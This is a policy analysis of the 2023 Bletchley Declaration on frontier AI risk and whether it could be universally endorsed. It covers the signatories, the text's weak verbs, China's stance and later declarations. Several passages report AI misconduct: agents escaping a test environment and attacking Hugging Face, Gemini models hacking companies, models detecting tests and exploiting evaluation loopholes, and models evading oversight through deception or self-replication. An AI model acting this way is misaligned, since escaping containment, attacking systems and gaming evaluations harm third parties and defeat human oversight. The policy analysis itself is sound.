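# The Bletchley Declaration as a basis for universal endorsement of frontier AI commitments

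## The Bletchley Declaration and the case for making it universal

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park.

That is unusual for a text on AI. Two days before the Declaration, the Group of Seven (G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the Hiroshima texts, its own principles and code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Because seven rich democracies wrote these among themselves, other governments may see little reason to adopt them. China has already endorsed the Declaration, so it looks like the better starting point for a statement on AI risk that every member of the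 United Nations endorses. Whether it is depends on several separate claims about the text and the politics around it.

### How the summit came about

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. A week earlier, dozens of experts had publicly compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and in May the G7's leaders had discussed a shared approach at their summit in Hiroshima. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, describes Sunak stressing the work of "likeminded allies" and companies on an international framework, but does not mention inviting China.

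By autumn the plan had widened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Sunak confirmed that he had invited China and admitted that some people would have excluded it. He argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. He also wanted the meeting to produce the first international statement on the nature of the risks. The risks he listed ranged from help with chemical and biological weapons to the complete loss of human control over AI. He called loss of control unlikely and noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued that leaders could hardly ignore it when the developers themselves were warning about it.

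British officials called their subject "frontier AI". In the Declaration, the term covers highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow systems with harmful capabilities, that match or exceed today's most advanced models. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The definition sets no fixed level of capability, so the models it covers change as the technology does, and the systems of 2023 stopped qualifying long ago.

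The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), explains why its subject was so narrow. Officials identified two kinds of risk as most likely to arise at the frontier. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over systems meant to stay in line with human values and intentions. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to bodies already working on them, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The hosts thus saw Bletchley as a complement to the G7's work, and setting the two against each other gives the Declaration a purpose they did not have in mind.

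The summit's narrow scope drew complaints weeks before it began, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported, and these continued at the summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants held a range of views on which risks should come first, and that many wanted present harms tackled at the same time as frontier ones. This matters for universality because most countries have no company near the frontier but have plenty of experience of present harms.

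The meeting was also deliberately small. Officials planned for around 100 participants from "a small number of countries", companies, universities and civil society groups, and about 150 representatives came.

### Who agreed, and to what kind of text

The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of "the countries represented", which names the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

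| Region | Parties to the Declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; also the European Union |
| Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
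| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Oceania | Australia; New Zealand (from October 2024) |

Every G7 member has agreed to the Declaration. Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Pakistan have not, and only three African countries have. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 164 have not agreed to the text in their own name. Twenty-one of those are linked to it through their EU membership, and the other 143 have no link to it.

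Sources differ slightly on how many countries endorsed the declaration. One line of the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), counts the EU among the 28 countries. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gave 29 countries plus the EU, a figure that only became correct a year later, when New Zealand joined.

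A country's absence from the Declaration's list of countries is poor evidence that its government objects to anything in the text, because the list reflects who attended the summit. The Declaration lists Chile but not New Zealand, whereas the list of confirmed attendees on another page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), updated on 31 October 2023, has New Zealand but not Chile. RNZ explained that New Zealand was left off the Declaration because it had no representative at the summit.

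The Declaration also shows that countries can join later, one at a time, without going through the United Nations. The official page, last updated in February 2025, lists New Zealand as the only addition. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister responsible, Collins, called it "the UK's Bletchley Declaration". The phrase is friendly, but it would be awkward if 193 governments were supposed to regard the text as their own.

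The published text of the Declaration has a list of countries and no signature block, so it is safer to say that governments "agreed" to it than that they "signed" it. British officials used both words, although a common impression is that they said "agreed" and the press said "signed". The government's press release says that countries agreed to and endorsed the Declaration, but it also quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on an agreement "signed by attendees". Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that every nation represented had signed, and Australia's minister, Husic, said the same in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. The Reuters reporters James and Suleiman wrote "agreed" in *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023).

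The choice has no legal effect, because the Declaration is a political declaration, a statement of governments' shared views and intentions that creates no legal obligation. Signing a treaty, by contrast, is a step towards being bound by it. A government that puts its name to a political declaration and then ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer.

The Declaration is also a club text, meaning that a limited group of states negotiated and agreed it outside any body open to all. The Hiroshima texts are club texts too, but the Bletchley group included Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which the Hiroshima group did not. China's participation does not make the Declaration global. Sunak came close to suggesting that it was when he told the summit that "the whole international community has agreed" to an expert panel on AI science, but the agreement came from the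 governments at the summit.

Universal endorsement would mean approving a text on behalf of all 193 United Nations members, normally through a resolution of the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly often adopts resolutions by consensus, which means that no member insists on a vote, even if some disagree with parts of the text. Endorsement by consensus would therefore require only that no government publicly opposed the Declaration, which is easier to achieve than 193 separate decisions to support it.

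### The argument in five premises

No government, United Nations official or scholar appears to have proposed asking the General Assembly to endorse the Bletchley Declaration. The argument here is reconstructed from statements people made for other purposes.

The closest scholarly work to the case for universal endorsement is *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a paper on policy and technology that discusses the G7's code of conduct alongside the Declaration. It says China's participation had been highly uncertain, and that the eventual agreement suggests inclusive forums with a fairly narrow focus on safety and security may be possible. It does not recommend that anyone endorse the Declaration. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a comment co-written by a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, also treats the joint agreement of China, the EU and the United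 States as the remarkable thing about the summit.

At Bletchley, UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead offered the United Nations as "an inclusive, equitable and universal platform" for coordinating AI governance, as quoted in UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). He also told the delegates that AI risks "do not demand new principles", since the United Nations Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already supply them (*Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). According to the UK government's account of his meeting with Sunak that day, *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), the summit's discussions would inform the recommendations of the UN's advisory body.

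The Declaration itself does contain a hook. The countries resolved to "broaden" their cooperation on frontier risk "with further countries" and to work through existing international forums. From there the argument goes like this:

1. The Declaration contains something worth having every government affirm.
2. China accepts it.
3. The G7's Hiroshima texts would do worse.
4. The General Assembly can take the Declaration up, and the members who were not at Bletchley would accept it.
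5. The governments that agreed to it in 2023 still hold to it.

If all five are true, the Declaration is a better candidate for universal endorsement than the texts of the G7.

The first premise needs stating because a text can win everyone's approval by containing nothing that anyone would refuse. The Declaration does contain a warning of possible catastrophic harm and a statement that frontier developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The Assembly would be adding to existing international texts on AI, so whether this content justifies the diplomatic effort depends partly on how much of it is new. According to the Chair's Summary, countries at Bletchley recognised that a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, already had the broadest international reach of any such text. The Declaration's contribution therefore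 has to be its treatment of frontier risk.

The argument is appealing mostly because China accepted the declaration, but that acceptance was an agreement to one text on one day. China did not sign the declaration from the Seoul summit in 2024, then signed the one from Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. China could not veto a resolution in the Assembly, but it could call for a vote and end any consensus. A statement on frontier AI would lose much of its purpose without the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

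The comparison with the G7 depends entirely on the third premise. Without it, the other four would show at most that the Declaration is a decent candidate. The Hiroshima texts could still be a better one, or the Assembly could endorse both. Beyond noting that the G7 is a smaller group, a defender has to show that governments outside it would find its texts harder to accept, or that those texts are less fit for governments to affirm.

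The fourth premise assumes both that the Assembly can deal with AI and that governments with no part in drafting the Declaration would approve it. The first claim is easier to support. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI without a vote (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024), and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The second claim is harder to support. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the United Nations advisory body, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations. A supporter of universal endorsement can argue that it would fill this gap, but a diplomat from one of the 118 might reply that it is strange to fill it with a text already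 finished at a summit held by others.

The fifth premise depends on whether governments still support the declaration. Sunak and Biden have both left office, the summits after Bletchley took up other subjects, and a political declaration has no mechanism for holding a new government to its predecessor's commitments. If the United States no longer supports the text, it has lost the joint US and Chinese backing that made it attractive, regardless of China's position.

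Changes that support one premise can also weaken another. Suppose the absent members would accept the Declaration only if it said more about development or the harms they already face. The Assembly could add that to a resolution, which would strengthen the fourth premise. But China and the United States agreed to the wording of November 2023, and their agreement does not extend to a longer text that neither has seen. Loosening the language creates a similar problem. Fewer demands would make the Declaration easier for 164 more governments to approve, but each would be affirming less.

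## What the Declaration asks of the countries that agreed to it

A government that agrees to the Bletchley Declaration accepts a description of the risks from frontier AI and resolves to keep working on them with other governments. It does not have to pass a law, test a model, publish a result or report an accident. The argument's first premise, that the text contains something worth having every government affirm, therefore depends mostly on its description of the risks.

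### The risks the governments recognised

Only part of the Declaration deals with frontier risk. The UK government's official version opens with two paragraphs mainly about opportunities in health, education, food security, clean energy and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The next paragraph covers everyday risks, including those related to human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. The governments call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm the urgency of addressing them. But the agenda later in the text covers only frontier risk, so the everyday harms have no work programme of their own.

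In the Declaration, the countries "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build up their capacity in AI, but they don't offer money or say who should provide it. Separately, the UK government recorded in its Chair's Summary of the summit that it had announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

The fourth paragraph covers the two dangers of frontier AI that British officials had chosen for the summit, misuse and loss of control. The governments describe the second as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Such problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict. The governments are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation.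 The best-known sentence in the Declaration follows, recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The paragraph is cautious. It describes risks that "may arise" from "potential" misuse, and gives no probability, date or account of how a catastrophe would unfold. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and pointed out that it does not go as far as AI takeover or human extinction. Even so, the governments make the claim in their own name rather than attributing it to worried experts or the companies, and by including "unintentional" they accept that a catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting one.

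### What the governments want from developers

In one of two sentences about the developers of frontier AI, the governments affirm that these developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Developers are to meet this responsibility through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The text does not specify who should do the testing, when they should do it, or what should happen if a model does badly. It also does not define "unusually powerful", so a developer can argue that the description does not cover its model.

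In the other sentence, the governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Because the governments are asking for information about plans, a company could publish an excellent plan, fail to follow it and not disclose the results, and still do most of what they ask here.

The leading companies had published safety policies the week before the summit. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, welcomed both the policies and the governments' call for transparency. But his group had analysed the policies and found that they lacked key details, and he wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee them from outside. The Declaration does not provide for such oversight.

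### What the governments resolve to do themselves

The governments "resolve" to do four things: work together on AI risks in general, "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on risks from frontier AI, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. They also "look forward" to meeting again in 2024.

The Declaration sets a two-part agenda for frontier risk. First, the countries will identify risks of shared concern and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, which they will keep up to date as capabilities increase. Second, they will build "respective risk-based policies". These include more transparency from private developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside government.

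The verbs vary a good deal in strength, and the weaker ones do much of the work.

| Verb | What it applies to | What a government takes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welcome (three times) | Mostly other people's work, such as earlier international efforts and development policies | Nothing |
| Recognise, note | Among other things, that approaches such as common principles and codes of conduct are relevant | Nothing beyond acknowledging the point |
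| Encourage (once) | Transparency and accountability about plans | Nothing further if developers ignore the encouragement |
| Affirm (five times) | That AI should be safe, and that frontier developers bear a particularly strong responsibility | An opinion that critics can quote back at it |
| Resolve (four times) | Cooperation, a research network, dialogue and research | An intention about its own conduct |

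The words "commit", "undertake" and "shall" do not appear in the Declaration. The British government nevertheless wrote in its Chair's Summary that the Declaration "committed countries" to collaborate further on the science, and the lawyer O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, called it "a non-binding commitment".

Qualifiers weaken the text further. Some form of "appropriate" appears nine times.

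| Qualifier | Where it appears | What it takes away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "as appropriate act" | Cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risk | Any duty to act on a risk that governments have identified and understood |
| "collaborating as appropriate" | The agenda item on national policies | Any duty to coordinate those policies |
| "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Twice, on classifying risks and on national policies | A common standard, since a country without a law on frontier AI can cite its legal framework as it stands |
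| "context-appropriate" | Transparency and accountability | Any minimum amount of information, and any fixed audience for it |
| "should endeavour to" | Involving a broad range of partners | Any assurance that countries outside the group will take part |

The governments agreed to identify and understand the risks, but to act on them only "as appropriate". That qualifier is probably the most important wording in the Declaration. It makes the Declaration firmest about science, which is also where it has produced the most.

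### Whether anyone would have broken their word

If a company released a very powerful model that nobody outside the company had tested, the release would not break any commitment made in the Declaration. The Declaration affirms that developers should test their models but does not require outside testing, so in-house tests would be enough. A company that skipped even those would fall short of the responsibility the Declaration describes, but the company never agreed to it. Its home government did, but the Declaration's agenda is for each country to build its own policies, with no deadline and no requirement to make outside testing compulsory.

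The next day a smaller group agreed to a firmer statement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. According to the Chair's Summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Any of those companies would look bad if it released a model without outside testing, though even this statement imposes no legal duty. Of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Declaration, 18 were not part of the statement, including China, India, Brazil and all three African countries.

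The host country still could not prevent such a release. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, launched at the summit as the AI Safety Institute, relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to new models before release. Yet Britain has arguably done more than most parties to carry out the Declaration, because the institute is the kind of public expertise that the agenda calls for. A government can therefore carry out the Declaration well and still have no power to stop a company from releasing an untested model.

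A government that keeps its evaluation results secret is even easier to defend under the Declaration. The Declaration calls for transparency from "private actors" developing frontier AI but has no matching clause about governments, so withholding a particular result breaks no promise. A government can also have good reasons to withhold one, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. A critic could reply that nobody can build a shared understanding from secret results, and a government that shared nothing with anyone for years would be hard to defend.

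In the testing statement, the governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". This would help a country with no frontier company more than anything in the Declaration would, because its people will be using models that others built and tested. But the most sensitive information seems likely to stay among allies. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, an announcement of a renewed partnership between the UK and Canada in 2026, describes plans to share information on AI security. Sensitive reports would go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, so most parties to the Declaration would not see them.

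The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to what the governments had warned about. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 to losing control of AI agents that were supposed to be working in a secure test environment. The agents coordinated to break out and then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The loss of control was unintended and happened in cybersecurity, one of the two fields the governments had singled out. The Declaration also covers agents still under test, because it says developers must consider safety "across the AI lifecycle".

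Even in this case, it is hard to find a broken promise. The United States had not resolved to make its companies contain their test systems, warn other governments about an escape or compensate the victim. The Declaration calls for transparency about plans, but nothing in it covers reporting an incident after it happens. According to Millar, Google announced on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. The announcement came four months after the hacks, but the Declaration sets no deadline for disclosure.

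The best case against the United States rests on the word "actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh took the actors with the special responsibility to be mostly large technology companies and "the governments of countries that house them". If he is right, the US government shares the responsibility for what OpenAI's agents did. But the Declaration refers to "actors developing frontier AI capabilities", which describes OpenAI much better than it describes the US government. Even if the government does share a general responsibility, it did not promise to take any particular precaution by accepting it.

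A government would have to do something fairly drastic to break its commitments under the Declaration. Withdrawing from all cooperation on frontier risk would count, because the countries resolved to "sustain" that cooperation and set no end date. Refusing to support any international research on frontier safety would probably count too. A government that announced that AI posed no catastrophic risk would contradict what it had agreed to, though it could say that new evidence had changed its mind.

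### The complaint that the Declaration is vague

*The Bletchley Declaration and the future of AI*, an opinion article in Gulf News, argues that the text's general language "leaves crucial gaps". It adds that the text does not explain which human rights AI threatens or how, and relies on terms such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy". The governments do not define either term, so this criticism seems right about the opening paragraphs.

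The criticism that the Declaration is vague is less convincing for the paragraph on frontier risk, which names specific dangers in particular fields. Some people also disagreed with that paragraph, which suggests that it has content. The Next Web quoted Lewis Liu, chief executive of the machine-learning company Eigen Technologies, who blamed its "apocalyptic warning" on poor analysis and the agenda of big technology companies. A delegation at the United Nations could raise the same objection.

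A more serious worry is that a weak statement can take the place of a law. Mulgan argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that technology companies favour interesting but low-impact initiatives, nearly always as an alternative to legislation, and calls the Bletchley summit "a prime example". A writer for PoliticsHome asked whether the summit was a distraction that would lead to "performative and non-binding policy", and preferred the binding AI convention that the Council of Europe was then negotiating.

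Britain hosted the summit and still has no frontier AI law three years later, which fits Mulgan's argument. But this does not show that the Declaration was the cause, since the EU agreed to the same text and went on to pass its AI Act. A binding treaty would not necessarily solve the problem, because negotiation can weaken a treaty too. The PoliticsHome article reported that some states, including the UK and the United States, wanted to exclude the private sector from the convention.

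Defenders of the Declaration can reply that loose wording made agreement possible. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, conceded that the text contained few firm commitments, but thought this was to be expected from the first text of its kind and from a compromise among rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than it looks. It is tempting to point to the testing statement, which was firmer and attracted far fewer countries. However, Meyer also quotes Oliver Dowden, then the deputy prime minister, saying before the sessions ended that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some of them, where like-minded countries were working together. China's absence from the testing statement may therefore reflect who was in the room, and tells us little about what China would have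 refused. (The sharper wording that China did not sign at Seoul in 2024 is a better comparison.)

If the reply is right, it also weakens the case for universal endorsement, because the flexibility that helped the United States and China agree is also why the Declaration doesn't address untested releases or escaped agents. A General Assembly resolution endorsing the same words would have the same omissions, but for 193 countries.

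A second reply is that it is useful for governments to jointly acknowledge a risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it "tremendously heartening" that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed, and took this as a sign that more agreement was possible than people tend to think. He said the real test would be whether countries then cooperated on concrete governance, and he hoped the Seoul summit would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring.

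An acknowledgement of risk has some practical uses even without such standards. Opponents of regulation can no longer claim that no serious government believes in catastrophic risk. Officials can cite wording that their counterparts in other countries have accepted. Most importantly, governments that agree a risk may exist have a reason to fund research into it, and at Bletchley they arranged for someone to investigate.

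### The International AI Safety Report

The day after the Declaration, the countries at the summit agreed to support a report on the science of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) ties the report directly to the Declaration's agenda of building a shared scientific understanding. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the work, and the countries would send representatives to a panel advising him. Mexico is on the list of countries for the report but not on the Declaration's list.

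The governments decided from the start that Bengio's team would summarise existing research and not make policy recommendations. That probably made the report easier to support, since governments didn't have to accept any particular view about regulation.

A first version of the International AI Safety Report came out in 2024, and The Logic's *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review". The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries include China and every other country that has agreed to the Declaration except the United States.

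The Declaration still shapes what the report covers. The team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and quoted the Declaration to explain this focus. That edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had addressed. The team said it wanted to complement broader assessments, including those of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

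Bengio and colleagues also reported in 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers, including those outside the companies, could therefore miss dangerous capabilities. The report also found that 12 companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. The governments at Bletchley had encouraged this sort of transparency about plans. Most such risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law.

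Governments make some use of the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, presents the report's findings to the Australian public and names the country's representative on the panel. It is less clear whether the report has changed any government's policy. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It is useful that China's nominee took part in a review of the evidence, but this does not mean that China has accepted the conclusions.

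It is also unclear how much credit the Declaration deserves. Britain commissioned the report and supplied the secretariat, and might have done both without any declaration. The summit added a group of governments, including China, that had agreed the subject was worth studying and were willing to nominate experts. A purely British report probably would not have attracted them.

### Whether later texts have filled the gaps

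The third reply to the complaint about vagueness is that a first text can be general if later ones add the detail. The Chair's Summary from Bletchley lists eight topics for future sessions, several of them far stricter than anything in the Declaration. Some participants wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing. Others suggested that developers might have to prove certain models safe before deploying them, or that governments should test models early in training. Another proposal was an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

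Progress on that list has been slow, at least in Britain, which wrote it down. In November 2026, the House of Commons committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. The first is close to what participants had discussed three years earlier.

Six American companies made more specific promises in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The other countries that agreed to the Declaration have no part in the accord.

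An international text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed in November. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Its opening resembles the Bletchley text in describing global risks that no single actor can manage, but it goes further on conduct. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies that joined agreed to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Those promises are directly relevant to an untested release and to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

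Only six countries had joined when BetaKit reported on it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies had also joined, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The text remains open to new endorsements. For now, far fewer governments have endorsed the international texts that are more detailed than the Declaration.

Lawyers writing in Baker McKenzie's *International* have asked whether the Declaration could lead to something binding. They compare AI with aviation, where a convention created a global body that aligns the rules for flying, but they note that aviation is fairly self-contained, while AI is used in almost every industry. The House of Commons committee has nonetheless called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. Negotiators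 could copy the Declaration's paragraph on frontier risk into a convention's preamble almost unchanged, but they would have to write the duties from scratch.

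## What China's agreement does and does not show

China is on the Declaration's list of countries, so the argument's second premise, that China accepts the text, was true in November 2023. But universal endorsement also requires China to let the General Assembly adopt the same text years later, and a firmer resolution would require China to accept stricter wording. There is some evidence on both points. Six months after Bletchley, China took part in talks in Seoul but did not agree to the stricter statement that ministers produced there.

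### The delegation at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), and spoke at the opening session on 1 November. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* quotes the official event translation, in which Wu offered to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides". He also promised that China would contribute to a governance framework based on wide consensus. According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), he said China would work with Western governments to manage the risk.

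The official Chinese account gives more space to development. In Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, which a Chinese government website carried, the delegation calls the summit an important platform for dialogue. It also asks for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, promotes China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and looks forward to an international mechanism "with universal participation". The report doesn't mention the Declaration.

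This omission was probably not a snub, because Xinhua filed the report on the day the Declaration came out and other state outlets did name it. China Daily described the agreement and gave its title. The next day, Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) reported, with some exaggeration, that the Declaration says AI poses a catastrophic risk to humanity. It also quoted Li Zonghui, a Chinese legal scholar, who expected people to look back on the Declaration as the origin of AI governance. All of this coverage was in English and mostly for foreigners, so it is better evidence of how Beijing wanted the agreement to look abroad than of how seriously officials took it at home.

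Some of the excitement at the time was overdone. Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, called the Declaration the first international agreement that China and the United States had both signed since 2018. The 2018 agreement, on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, was a treaty rather than a political declaration. If political declarations count, Bletchley was not even the first of 2023, because both countries had endorsed a call to action on military AI at a summit in The Hague that February.

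### China's own Initiative

The plan that China's vice-minister promoted at Bletchley came from the president. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document. The document is dated 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened and the same day that the G7 published its Hiroshima texts. Circulation is a formality and does not mean that the Assembly approved the Initiative, but the request shows that China wanted the discussion to happen at the United Nations.

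China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) overlaps with the Declaration on safety. China wants developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", and it wants a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It also warns about terrorists and criminal groups misusing AI. The Initiative doesn't use the term "frontier" or mention catastrophe, though it refers to "unpredictable risks".

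The two texts differ more on who gets to develop AI. In the Initiative, China makes several demands that are not in the Declaration. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system, and that AI technologies should be publicly available on open-source terms. It also supports talks within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

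The line about coercive measures reads like a reply to American export controls. NBC DFW noted that the United States had announced new restrictions in 2023 on selling two of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. China therefore agreed to the Declaration during a dispute over chips, and without getting its main demands into the text. This is the best evidence that its agreement had some value. The agreement suggests that bad relations with Washington need not stop China from agreeing to a modest statement on AI risk.

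### The testing statement and the leaders' group

Neither China nor any Chinese company was part of the second day's statement on safety testing. According to the UK government's record of the session, governments would arrange outside testing in collaboration with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The participants planned to include more countries later and to help developing countries build testing skills, but China would have difficulty meeting the "aligned interests" condition.

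It is unclear whether Wu attended the meeting on testing. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* places him in the closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day and adds that nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, implies that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Both could be right if Wu joined some of the second day's meetings but missed the one on testing. Neither account suggests that China was offered the testing statement and refused it.

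The Chinese newspaper Global Times cited the deputy prime minister's remark about sessions for "like-minded" countries, along with earlier reports that Britain had considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the programme. Qin An, a security scholar, told the paper that these countries were forming a "small circle" against China.

The ten countries behind the testing statement met again, with the EU, by video on the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024 and agreed to the Seoul Declaration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders promised to keep supporting the G7's code of conduct and called for cooperation to protect "democratic values". In an annex, they stated their intention to build a network for the science of AI safety. China's absence from these texts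 is poor evidence about its view of frontier risk, since the leaders' group did not include China and the wording suited the countries that were in it.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The meeting on the second day in Seoul, 22 May 2024, is a much better test because China attended. Ministers and officials met in person, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The statement covers many of the same topics as the Bletchley Declaration but is more specific about the risks and what governments should do.

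| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Special concern about biotechnology, with no mention of weapons | Models that could help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission |
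| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe"; the word "catastrophic" does not appear |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Governments recognise their "increasing role" in promoting "credible external evaluations" |
| Thresholds | None | A plan to identify severe-risk thresholds, with proposals hoped for before the next summit |
| Arms control | No treaty named | The conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and a Security Council resolution |

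The main novelty is the severe-risk threshold, a level of model capability at which the risk would be severe without safeguards. If governments agreed on one, it would be much easier to say that a particular company had released a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to do under the Bletchley text.

China did not join the Seoul statement, although the text is still soft and would have required very little of it. The ministers "plan" to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, and have the "ambition" of developing proposals. They describe themselves as "committed" four times, all in the passages on innovation and inclusivity rather than safety. They recognise a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes military systems.

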